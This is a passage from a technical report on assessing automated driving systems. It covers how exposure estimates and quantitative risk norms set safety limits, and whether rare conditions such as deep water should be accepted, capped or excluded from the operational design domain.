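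Analysts also can't define the hazards of an ADS separately from driving situations. Weak brakes are a hazard to a human driver who expects full braking, but they may be harmless in an ADS that detects the weakness and slows down.

The last objection is that HARA uses one frequency for all times and places. Snow is common in January and absent in July, so a design based on one figure may be needlessly cautious for much of the year. Warg and colleagues would rather let the vehicle get current information from its sensors, roadside equipment, online services or stored local statistics.

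Analysts could reduce some of these problems within HARA, for example by grouping similar situations or grading winter separately. The effect of the ADS on its own exposure is harder to account for, because analysts can't tell from data on human drivers how often a system that doesn't exist yet will need to brake hard.

### Why the reasoning can become circular

Warg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. For a car with a human driver, the exposure grade depends on how often the driver needs to brake much harder than that to avoid a crash.

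Now suppose the car has an ADS, and its developer has programmed it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable. It will plan ahead to avoid such braking, so it will very rarely need more than 4 m/s². An analyst could then give the situation a low exposure grade and set less demanding requirements for the brakes. But this reasoning is circular, because the low grade is correct only if the planning software drives cautiously, which the safety case also has to prove.

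If a later update changes the comfort setting to allow brisker driving and shorten trips, the vehicle will brake hard more often, and the old grade for the brakes will be wrong even though the brakes haven't changed.

An ADS that knows about the fault can compensate for it. Ignoring reaction time, the distance needed to stop is

Stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 m. If it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24 m, but it can still stop in about 12 m if it drives at 35 km/h instead. Warg and colleagues therefore don't treat any fixed braking capability as critical to safety, as long as the ADS can determine its current capability and drive accordingly.

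Developers can escape this circularity by assuming a driving style, estimating the exposure it produces, deriving requirements and repeating the analysis whenever the style changes, much as in the iterative method of Neurohr and colleagues. Warg and colleagues reply that such a method still depends on a complete list of scenarios.

### Exposure taken from human drivers

The same objection applies to exposure measured on the road. De Gelder and Elrofai's team, for example, counted cut-ins in front of human drivers. Putze and colleagues argue that exposure to such scenarios must depend on the automated driving system. A system that leaves longer gaps than those drivers did might attract more cut-ins, though it would have more room during each one.

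Putze and colleagues find the same assumption in an example in ISO 21448. The example starts from an acceptable rate of harm and works back to the tolerable rate of a hazardous behaviour, which is a behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to a hazard:

Tolerable rate = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃)

*P*₁ is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where the behaviour is dangerous, *P*₂ that nobody averts the harm, and *P*₃ that the harm has the severity in question. The example treats all three as known from field data.

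Suppose the hazardous behaviour is following a lorry too closely to avoid ice that falls from it, and the acceptable rate is one injury in 10 million hours. In human driving data, a lorry is ahead 5% of the time. If *P*₂ is 50% and *P*₃ is 20%, the ADS may follow too closely once in 50,000 hours. But if the ADS has a lorry ahead 20% of the time, the tolerable rate falls to once in 200,000 hours. Demonstrating that lower rate at 95% confidence, with no occurrences, takes about 600,000 hours of testing instead of about 150,000.

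Putze and colleagues say the figure could change in this way if the ODD consists only of traffic jams, the ADS operates only behind another vehicle, or its route planner favours motorways. They therefore want developers to validate every probability for the particular system or justify using a value from elsewhere. They also note that ISO's formula covers one hazardous behaviour in one kind of situation, while the same harm usually has several possible causes whose contributions have to be added.

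*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) still recommends deriving exposure from data that vehicles upload as they drive, then combining it with crash probability and injury severity across the whole ODD. The objection mostly doesn't apply if the data come from the same ADS, at least until a software update changes its driving style, but a developer has no such data before the first deployment.

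How much a vehicle's driving changes its exposure depends on the condition. A vehicle doesn't cause rain or darkness, so weather records and operating schedules can give a reasonable estimate of exposure to them. Close following, hard braking and cut-ins depend much more on how the vehicle drives. A developer deciding whether to include rain in an ODD can therefore rely on outside data for the amount of rain, but not for how often the vehicle ahead will be too close when it rains.

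### The quantitative risk norm

As a replacement, Warg and colleagues propose a quantitative risk norm (QRN), a set of maximum frequencies for the consequences of driving. They group consequences by severity into consequence classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and each class has its own limit. They don't specify the number of classes or the limits. The norm can also include classes for events that injure nobody, such as damaged bodywork or a manoeuvre that forces someone else to brake sharply.

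Engineers can't easily design a vehicle to avoid "moderate injuries", so they next define incident types. Most of these describe what the vehicle hits and how fast. For example, one type is a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, at less than 10 km/h, and another is the same collision at 10 to 70 km/h. A third is passing within 1 m of the person at more than 10 km/h without contact. Each incident type becomes one safety goal, which is to keep such incidents below a stated frequency.

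An incident type can contribute to several consequence classes. For each class, the contributions from all *n* incident types must add up to less than the limit:

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ < limit for the class

Here *f*₁ is the fraction of incidents of the first type that have a consequence in this class, and so on for the other types. In Warg and colleagues' example, 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the safety goal limits slow collisions to 1 per million hours, they use up 0.7 per million hours of the light-injury budget and 0.3 of the moderate-injury budget.

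The table adds faster collisions and limits for each class. All figures are per million hours. Warg and colleagues made up the 70/30 split for illustration, and the other figures are invented here.

| | Incidents allowed | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions below 10 km/h | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Collisions at 10–70 km/h | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
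| Limit for the class | | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This allocation fails because moderate injuries exceed their limit. The developer could reduce slow collisions to 0.6 per million hours, which would lower moderate injuries to 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, or leave slow collisions unchanged and reduce fast ones. Either change would meet the limit, so engineers can choose the easier one. Warg and colleagues add an ethical restriction, because a design could otherwise meet the limits even if all the deaths were of children.

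The calculation doesn't refer to rain, lorries or braking capability, so it needs no list of situations. Its completeness depends on the incident types. If they don't overlap and together include every conceivable incident, the safety goals cover every crash. This is much easier to achieve for crashes than for situations, because a final category can include everything not named elsewhere. But adding this category doesn't show that the vehicle stays below its limit, and engineers still have to look for the unusual events that belong in it.

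The percentages reintroduce some dependence on the ADS. If it brakes late, its slow collisions may mostly happen at 9 km/h instead of 3 km/h, and more than the assumed 30% of them may cause moderate injuries. Narrower speed bands reduce this error. Warg and colleagues recommend defining incident types so that each contributes to as few classes as possible, though they consider it too fine to separate a collision at 17 km/h from one at 19 km/h.

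#### One budget for all causes

A limit on collisions applies whatever causes them, so a developer can use one limit to cover broken hardware, software errors and the performance shortcomings that ISO 21448 otherwise treats separately.

The budget also shows a weakness in how ISO 26262 passes integrity levels down to components. A safety goal rated ASIL A may depend on thousands of software elements, each of which also gets ASIL A. If 2,000 elements each caused a violation once in 100 million hours, the goal would fail about once in 50,000 hours. Engineers could see this by adding the frequencies, but not from the ratings alone. ISO 26262 works for simpler functions because few elements contribute to any one goal.

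### What remains for the ODD and for exposure

The ODD determines where the norm must hold. Warg and colleagues place no other restriction on using the ADS, so they require the safety case to be valid throughout the ODD, regardless of where, when and how people use the vehicle. If the ODD includes snow, the safety case must hold even for an owner who drives mostly in snow.

*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of the Swedish research project that produced the norm, derives the ODD from use cases. In one, a person drives a lorry out of a terminal and hands over to the ADS on the highway. The developer models the conditions this use involves, ideally from representative data, and the ODD must include all of them. A company can apply the same norm to its other vehicles, even if it divides each vehicle's budget differently among incident types.

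Exposure analysis comes after these steps. It no longer determines the safety goals, but engineers need it to show that a particular design meets them. The 2025 *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses it in this way to predict injury rates. Like ISO 26262, the framework treats frequency and duration separately. For brief events, such as cut-ins, it combines their frequency with the probability that the system reacts wrongly. For lasting situations, it combines their duration with the rate of dangerous behaviour during them.

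In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) give an example norm for collisions with pedestrians, informed by Swedish injury data. It sets a minimum average time between collisions for each range of impact speed. This minimum is 100,000 hours below 10 km/h and rises tenfold with each further 10 km/h, up to a billion hours above 40 km/h. They also assume how often a pedestrian appears in the vehicle's way on each kind of road. Converting the norm into a limit per encounter, as Myers and Saigol do, gives the highest acceptable probabilities of a collision.

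| Road and speed | Hours between encounters | Highest chance of impact at 10–20 km/h | Highest chance of impact above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 30 km/h | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Urban, 50 km/h | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Urban, 70 km/h | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Highway, 100 km/h | 10,000,000 | No limit | 1 in 100 |

Suppose the ADS wants to drive at 60 km/h on the urban road in the third row, and simulations show that 5% of encounters at that speed would end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h. Such impacts would occur once in

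10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 hours.

The norm requires 1,000,000 hours, so the vehicle must drive more slowly or become better at avoiding pedestrians. To drive at the road's full 70 km/h, it would have to reduce the probability to 1%.

This calculation avoids much of the circularity because it separates how often pedestrians step into the road from how the vehicle responds, which an exposure grade for hard braking combines. The first depends mostly on the road, while the vehicle's speed and equipment determine whether it then needs to brake hard and whether it stops in time. A developer can therefore change the speed without measuring again how often pedestrians step out, as long as pedestrians don't change their behaviour in response.

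### Precautionary driving rules

Choosing the speed in this way is an example of precautionary safety, in which an ADS limits its driving based on what might happen as well as what its sensors detect. It slows down beside parked cars because a person could step out from between them, even if it detects nobody.

The safe speed depends on how well the developer knows the exposure. In *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2022) use confidence bounds on exposure and perception failures to set this speed, then raise it as field data accumulate. For example, if a fleet drives 3,000 hours on a type of road without a pedestrian stepping out, the data support an upper bound of one encounter per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. After 30,000 such hours, the bound would be one per 10,000 hours. Under Krook's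 norm, the acceptable probability of an impact at 10 to 20 km/h in each encounter would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the vehicle could drive faster with the same brakes.

An ADS can't always brake harder instead of driving slowly. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues consider a pedestrian who steps out while another vehicle follows close behind the ADS. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. When nobody is behind, the ADS can plan to brake harder and so drive faster within the risk norm. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) generalise the method and simulate the same two kinds of collision. They report a safety benefit from setting limits for several levels of injury.

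#### The 2025 safety argument

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, combine these ideas into part of a safety case. They start from the claim that the ADS is acceptably safe and divide it into claims that need separate evidence. The main ones are:

- The norm includes every type of loss, meaning an accident or near-accident, that could occur in the ODD.
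- The vehicle has a reliable model of its surroundings and of its own current capabilities, including how uncertain each estimate is.
- The precautionary rules keep the predicted frequency of each loss within the norm, and the vehicle obeys them.
- The models of exposure and of other road users' reactions are valid in the ODD, and the vehicle stays inside it.

Under the last claim, the ODD states where the norm applies and also marks where the developer's data and assumptions are good enough to use. If the developer adds a district or a type of weather, engineers must check the exposure models again. They should also continually compare the models with fleet data. They can update an exposure model without repeating all the safety work on perception, as long as the connections between the parts stay the same.

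The vehicle's software can apply the precautionary rules on the road in two ways. One part can propose paths while another rejects those that break the rules, or the planner can include the rules in its search for the best path. Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect the first method to need less computing and the second to make driving more efficient.

They say that engineers can collect data for exposure models independently of how the ADS works. This seems reasonable for animals running onto the road, but Putze's objection still applies to events that the vehicle helps to cause. The argument includes models of interaction with other road users partly for this reason. A cut-in model that ignored the gap the ADS leaves would be as unreliable as the human average.

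The argument is a plan, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues do not present a completed vehicle that satisfies it. They list unsolved problems, including how to get trustworthy uncertainty estimates from machine-learned perception and whether precautionary rules can cover every type of loss in a full ADS. The published examples so far mostly concern a few kinds of collision.

### Objections to the norm

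The lowest frequencies are very hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that impacts above 40 km/h happen less than once in a billion hours, a fleet would have to drive about 3 billion hours without one. Ten thousand robotaxis operating 16 hours a day would need 51 years to drive that long. Putze and colleagues regard direct testing by mileage as infeasible for this reason, and Popov and colleagues expect that even a failure probability of one in a million may be very hard to demonstrate for the software that plans the driving.

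Warg and colleagues propose dividing the target among redundant parts. If two sensing systems each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. Engineers can test for an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but they would also have to show that the errors are independent, and fog or darkness could easily affect both systems at once.

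*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) tested subset simulation on a deliberately weakened adaptive cruise control, with other vehicles cutting in front of it. The method produced injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random simulation with less than a thousandth of the samples. This saves computing time but doesn't make the simulation more realistic.

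Another limitation is that the norm doesn't determine which ODD to use. It can rule out an ODD in which the vehicle exceeds a limit, but a large ODD with slow driving and a small one with fast driving may both comply. Warg and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because a developer can trade sensor performance against driving style or remove a condition that would be difficult to verify. A developer could exclude a road where the vehicle could meet the norm only by driving too slowly to be useful.

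That decision depends on whether the limit applies to each road or to all driving together. At 60 km/h on the urban road in Krook's example, impacts at 10 to 20 km/h occur once every 200,000 hours. If the vehicle spent 10% of its time there and had no such impacts elsewhere, it would average one every 2 million hours overall, which satisfies the norm. In Gyllenhammar and colleagues' safety argument, the norm applies mainly to the whole fleet, but particular situations can have additional limits.

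Warg and colleagues also acknowledge that an explicit budget for deaths and injuries may seem controversial. They reply that existing standards also allow such harm, but integrity levels make it less visible, and errors such as the one with thousands of ASIL A elements are then harder to notice. German law shows why a developer might still hesitate to publish the figures. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), some passages in the rules on automated driving would prohibit automated vehicles if taken literally, because they imply a complete absence of risk. The passage on approving an ODD is more permissive, and compares the danger to people with the general risk typical of local traffic.

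## When is a rare condition too dangerous to allow?

A developer who has estimated the risk of driving in a condition still needs an acceptance criterion, the level below which that risk is tolerable. The choice of criterion matters most for rare conditions. If the criterion limits only the average risk over all driving, a system that is very dangerous on flooded roads can still pass because it rarely drives on them.

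### Where the limits come from

Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 26262 states no acceptance criterion. It prescribes measures that engineers trust to make the risk reasonable, but it doesn't quantify "reasonable". This caused little trouble with driver assistance, because a driver could overrule the system and the driver's ability served as the reference for accepted risk, but an ADS has no such driver.

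ISO 21448 requires developers to set acceptance criteria. In its initial risk evaluation, analysts can set a hazardous event aside only if its severity or controllability is zero. Putze and colleagues note that exposure is not considered at this stage, so analysts can't drop flooded roads just because they are rare. They consider this a step back from ISO 26262 and want ISO to justify it. Developers later compare the estimated risk with the criteria several times. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) write in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that developers must modify the system whenever it fails one of these comparisons.

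The standard doesn't insist on a numerical criterion, but it names four accepted ways to justify one. They treat rare conditions differently.

| Basis | What the developer has to show | Effect on a rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | The system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one | Good performance elsewhere can make up for it |
| Positive risk balance | The system causes less harm overall than human drivers | Good performance elsewhere can make up for it |
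| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth | The developer must adopt a cheap remedy, however rare the condition |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | Someone who often meets the condition may exceed the limit |

According to Putze and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires both that the residual risk be below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A developer therefore can't justify a dangerous condition under this standard by showing only that the total risk is low enough, although the standard leaves open what counts as unreasonable here too.

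UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, has a clause on risk assessment. Salem and colleagues report that it requires developers to identify hazards, and that the calculated probability of an incident must cover the whole causal chain and include a level of confidence. A developer who estimates that floods are rare would therefore have to state how confident they are in that estimate.

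#### The European figure

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets both the ODD and the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer must use these criteria to evaluate the residual risk "for the ODD", taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours.

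This figure is merely one example, not a legal limit, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance on the regulation. It is based on EU-wide accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars, so it doesn't reflect any particular ODD. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers derive a more suitable threshold from a comparable service, such as taxis for a robotaxi, and perhaps make it stricter, because the accident data include careless drivers. For comparison, Myers and Saigol estimate the British rate at 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving.

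The regulation also requires the vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk "when compared with comparable transport services and situations". The word "situations" gives an approval authority grounds to ask how the ADS compares with human drivers on flooded roads, not just on average. An amendment in March 2026 left these provisions unchanged. When the regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that manufacturers would set the accepted safety level for their own vehicles, and argued that authorities should set it.

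#### The UN regulation

A UN regulation on automated driving systems is close to taking effect. The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The formal notice to the countries concerned, dated 30 July, still describes the text as a draft, provisionally numbered 185 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, a period that still has almost two months to run in December 2026.

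According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and to keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains in the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer will therefore probably still have to propose and defend its own limit for a rare condition.

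### How rarity loosens the limit

The overall risk of an ADS is the sum of the risks from all the conditions it drives in:

Overall risk = Σ (exposure × conditional failure rate)

Exposure here is a share of operating time, and the conditional failure rate is per hour in the condition. If the developer allots part of the overall limit to one condition, the highest rate it can permit there is

Permitted conditional failure rate = allotted risk ÷ exposure

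Myers and Saigol's limit per encounter is the same calculation with exposure counted in encounters.

Suppose a developer adopts the EU's indicative figure as its overall limit and allots a tenth of it, 1 death in 100 million hours, to deep standing water. The vehicles spend 1 in every 10,000 hours in such water. To keep the example simple, assume that every dangerous failure kills one person. The permitted rate is then

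0.00000001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.0001 per hour,

or one fatal failure in 10,000 hours of driving in deep water. This is 1,000 times the overall limit, yet the system complies as long as the remaining conditions together stay within the other nine-tenths. If only 1 failure in 20 were fatal, the ADS could fail once in every 500 hours in the water.

The same allotment gives very different results at other levels of exposure.

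| Share of time in the condition | Permitted rate of fatal failures in it | Multiple of the overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million hours | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 hours | 100,000 |

The limit in the last row hardly restricts the design, because a system that killed someone once every four days of continuous driving in a condition would still pass.

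### The case for accepting the higher rate

The argument for this result is that expected harm is what matters. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million hours a year, 1,000 of them in deep water. At the permitted rates, it would cause 0.1 deaths a year in deep water and 0.9 in all other driving. Making the system perfect in deep water would prevent 0.1 deaths a year, while reducing the risk of ordinary driving by a fifth would prevent 0.18. A developer with a limited budget would therefore save more lives by working on ordinary driving.

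A uniform limit would have the opposite effect on engineers' priorities. If the ADS could cause no more than 1 death per 10 million hours in each condition, deep water could contribute only 1 death per 100 billion hours of total driving. Engineers might spend years meeting this limit and barely reduce the number of people killed.

Excluding a condition can also lead to more deaths if passengers then travel in a more dangerous way, which depends on how the ADS compares with human drivers in that condition. At one fatal failure in 10,000 hours, the ADS is almost 600 times as dangerous as average British driving, based on Myers and Saigol's figure. Human drivers are surely worse than average in deep water, but probably not by that much, so passengers would be safer with them or at home. For a condition that makes up 1% of driving, the permitted rate of fatal failures is only about six times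 the British average. If that condition is heavy rain at night, human drivers might do no better than the ADS, and excluding it could increase deaths.

#### Why rarity is a poor argument against exclusion

The expected-harm argument shows where to spend engineering effort. It gives less support to keeping a dangerous condition in the ODD, because excluding a rare condition is also cheap. In the example, the company would give up 1,000 hours of service a year and prevent 0.1 deaths, which is 10,000 hours of lost service for each death prevented. If deep water were ten times as common and the ADS equally bad at handling it, the company would give up 10,000 hours and prevent one death. The ratio is the same, because exposure multiplies both the harm and the lost service:

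Service lost per death prevented = exposure ÷ (exposure × conditional failure rate) = 1 ÷ conditional failure rate

If an hour of service is worth $50, excluding deep water costs $500,000 for each death prevented. A developer who valued a life at several million dollars would exclude deep water, and under ALARP would probably have to. If the conditional rate were one death per 10 million hours in deep water, the cost would be $500 million per death prevented, and exclusion would make little sense.

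This calculation assumes that the vehicle can recognise the condition and avoid it without creating other dangers, and that passengers have a safer alternative. Building a reliable water detector has a fixed cost, so exposure does matter when a company decides whether to develop one.

### Who bears the risk

An average can hide a high risk to particular people. Suppose a passenger's usual route runs through an underpass that often floods, so the passenger spends 1% of each year's riding time in deep water instead of 0.01%. At the permitted rate, the passenger's risk from the water alone would be 1 death in a million hours, ten times the overall limit. Over 400 hours of riding a year, the passenger would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying there, compared with a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying from any failure of the ADS for a passenger whose average risk is at the overall limit.

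The people at risk may also be outside the car and receive none of the benefit. In the extreme case, which Warg and colleagues rule out for their risk norm, all the permitted deaths are of children. This could happen if children turned out to be harder for the vehicle to avoid than adults. Warg and colleagues think this would hardly be acceptable, even if the total number of deaths were well below the number human drivers cause.

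In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic. He expects any such pattern to make automated vehicles less acceptable to society, especially when the risk falls on a vulnerable group or is clearly higher than with human drivers. He doesn't believe people would accept a dramatic rise in the deaths of schoolchildren even if total deaths fell.

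A count of incidents isn't enough to identify a hot spot. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) points out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department (15%) were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Whether residents bear an unusual risk depends on how much of the robotaxis' driving was there. If the district also had 15% of the driving hours, the rate per hour was no higher than elsewhere. Fire crews may also be called to the district more often, which would give them more chances to encounter a robotaxi. The figure is a good reason to measure exposure by district, but it doesn't establish that the risk was uneven.

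EU law forbids an ADS to weigh lives by personal characteristics when it can't avoid putting someone's life at risk. It also forbids an ADS to put the people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. These rules apply to choices in an emergency. They don't address a system that detects children later than adults, because such a system makes no choice between them.

### Why the evidence is weakest for rare conditions

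The permitted rate is only as accurate as the exposure estimate used to calculate it. If deep water occurs in 1 in 1,000 hours rather than 1 in 10,000, a system that just meets the permitted rate will cause 1 death in 10 million hours in deep water alone, which uses up the whole overall limit.

Errors in exposure estimates are likely to make the limits on some dangerous conditions too loose. Suppose a developer estimates the exposure to 100 conditions from limited data. Some estimates will be too low and others too high. The conditions with the lowest estimates get the loosest limits, and a disproportionate number of those estimates will be too low.

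A looser limit might at least seem easier to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the ADS fails less than once in 10,000 hours in deep water, engineers need about 30,000 hours in deep water without a fatal failure. But the fleet spends only 1 in 10,000 hours there, so it would have to drive 300 million hours in all. In general, the driving required is

3 ÷ (allotted risk ÷ exposure) ÷ exposure = 3 ÷ allotted risk

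For a given allotment, verifying a rare condition through ordinary driving takes as long as verifying a common one, because exposure cancels out. A rare condition is easier to verify only if engineers can reproduce it on a test track or in simulation, and then the result depends on how realistic the reproduction is.

Myers and Saigol suggest using less serious events as evidence where serious ones are too rare to count, since minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. This seems reasonable for following distances, but it may not work for deep water, where a car could pass through many shallow floods without trouble and then stall or float in a deeper one.

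#### Hazards without an estimate

Developers can allocate risk only to conditions they have thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards and for relying on assumptions that date from vehicles with a human supervisor. Without a driver, the ADS must also handle conditions that nobody foresaw.

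Each such event may be negligible on its own, but in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects automated vehicles to face a "heavy tail", a very large number of different rare events whose combined risk is too great to ignore. For example, if 10,000 unlisted conditions each caused 1 death per 10 billion hours, together they would cause 1 death per million hours, ten times the EU's indicative figure.

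Ciuffo and colleagues expect most of the remaining risk from performance limits to arise in rare conditions of this kind. They warn that simply adding up the residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend combining the figures with qualitative arguments. They nevertheless compare a "global residual risk", combined from all the scenarios, with a threshold. A developer who follows their guidance needs some way to account for scenarios missing from the list.

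### When many vehicles fail together

Expected harm also does not reflect how deaths are spread over time. Over a decade, one death a year and ten deaths in a single evening give the same average. Automated vehicles make the second pattern more likely because they share software, and a storm can put many of them in the same condition within an hour. If one vehicle misclassifies deep water as a wet road, others nearby will probably make the same error before anyone can intervene.

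A frequency limit applies equally to both patterns. Warg and colleagues tentatively suggest that an incident involving more than two parties can be treated as the sum of several two-party incidents. To guard against disasters, a developer would have to add a separate class for events with many victims and give it a stricter limit. This would require data on how often large parts of the fleet meet the same condition at the same time, which per-vehicle estimates don't provide.

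### How fleet size changes the picture

Consider a condition that a vehicle meets once in 100,000 hours. A robotaxi that drives 10 hours a day would meet it about once in 27 years, which is E1 on the frequency scale of ISO 26262. But a fleet of 4,488 such vehicles drives 16.4 million hours a year:

4,488 × 10 × 365 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 164

The fleet therefore meets the condition about 164 times a year, or three times a week. If the ADS mishandled 1 encounter in 100, it would fail more than once a year. After two or three such failures, the company would struggle to argue that the condition was unforeseeable.

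The concept-phase part of ISO 26262 requires analysts to estimate exposure as if every vehicle had the system, regardless of how many have it. This stops a manufacturer from claiming low exposure for an expensive option because few customers buy it. It also means that the grade doesn't depend on how many vehicles the manufacturer sells.

The limit on deaths applies to each hour of driving rather than to the whole fleet because a larger fleet provides more trips without making any passenger worse off. Under a fleet-wide limit, a large company would face a stricter standard than a small competitor with equally safe cars, and it could avoid that standard by splitting into two companies.

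Fleet size affects which improvements are worth making. At 1 death in 100 million hours, deep water would kill about 0.16 people a year in the fleet of 4,488, or 1.6 in ten years. A $10 million improvement that removed this risk would cost about $6 million per death prevented. With ten times as many vehicles, the cost per death prevented would be about $600,000. Under ALARP, a company may therefore have to fix a problem in a large fleet that it could reasonably leave alone in a small one.

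Limiting the size of the fleet also limits the harm while the estimates are still poor. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes the EU's small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year. Three years at that limit would produce a fleet about the size of the one in the example. The European Commission has begun to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking.

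### Capping the risk within a condition

The most direct remedy for concentrated risk is to add a cap on the rate within each condition, regardless of exposure. The permitted rate is then the lower of the cap and the allotted risk divided by exposure.

Suppose the cap is 1 death in a million hours, ten times the overall limit. If a condition is allotted 1 death in 100 million hours of total driving, the cap applies when that condition makes up less than 1% of driving. In deep water, the cap reduces the permitted rate from 1 death in 10,000 hours to 1 in a million, so the ADS would have to perform a hundred times better or stay out. The cap also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in estimated exposure. If deep water were ten times as common as estimated, a system at the cap would still cause only 1 death there per billion hours of total driving.

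One of the two main drawbacks of a cap is the amount of evidence it requires. Showing that the ADS meets the cap takes about 3 million hours of driving in deep water, and the fleet would need 30 billion hours of ordinary driving to accumulate that many. In practice, the developer would have to rely on simulation and track tests, or exclude the condition.

The other drawback is that the result depends on how analysts define a condition. If they define it narrowly enough, every system exceeds the cap. For instance, no vehicle can be safe in the condition "a pedestrian steps out 3 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h". If they use a broad condition such as "wet weather", the average hides the high risk during the hours spent in deep water. A regulator would need a fixed list of conditions at a sensible level of detail, and developers would argue about what belonged on it.

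#### Comparing with human drivers in the same condition

A cap could instead vary with how dangerous the condition is for people. Koopman and Widen argue in another paper against judging automated vehicles by net risk alone. Their criteria include a positive risk balance "for comparable conditions", fine-grained limits on risk, and measures to reduce the transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. A vehicle would have to satisfy all the criteria, so good motorway driving couldn't compensate for poor driving in floods.

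This approach wouldn't penalize an ADS for conditions that are dangerous for everyone. However, it requires human crash rates for each condition, and Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that detailed enough data may not exist. For example, few countries could estimate how many hours people drive through deep water. Myers and Saigol object to a related requirement that the ADS never do worse than a reference driver in any scenario. They fear that developers would have to copy the reference driver closely, even if a different style of driving were safer overall. This objection is weaker if the comparison covers broad conditions instead of single scenarios.

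#### Limits for particular groups

Developers could also set separate limits for children, cyclists or the residents of a district. Warg's incident types allow this, because a collision with a child can be a separate type with its own maximum frequency. But Warg and colleagues advise against distinctions that the vehicle can't act on, such as whether a pedestrian has haemophilia, which no sensor can detect. Children are easier to recognise, and the vehicle can slow down near schools.

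Each separate limit divides the data further and makes the estimates less certain. A limit for a district could also lead an operator to stop serving it, since that may be the easiest way to meet the limit. Residents would then lose the service because the vehicles had been dangerous there.

#### Rules that ignore probability

A regulator can judge some behaviour without using rates. Myers and Saigol propose that an ADS should fail its assessment if it causes a single collision while everyone else behaves reasonably, however rare the scenario. The European Commission's 2026 regulation similarly requires automated valet parking systems to avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in their path. This is feasible because these vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h and can stop almost immediately.

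An equivalent rule for floods might forbid the ADS to enter water unless it can detect that the water is shallow. Nobody would then need to know how common floods are, but vehicles would stop for harmless puddles, perhaps in fast traffic. Testers also can't prove that a system never breaks such a rule, even if they find no violations.

#### Allowing for ignorance

To account for uncertain estimates, a developer can use the upper confidence limit for exposure when it calculates the permitted rate, and reserve part of the overall limit for hazards nobody has listed. If half the EU's indicative figure is reserved, the known conditions must together stay below 1 death in 20 million hours. The developer will then exclude some conditions that the system could handle safely, because it has too little data on them. It also has to guess the size of the reserve, because it has no measurement of the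 risk from unlisted hazards.

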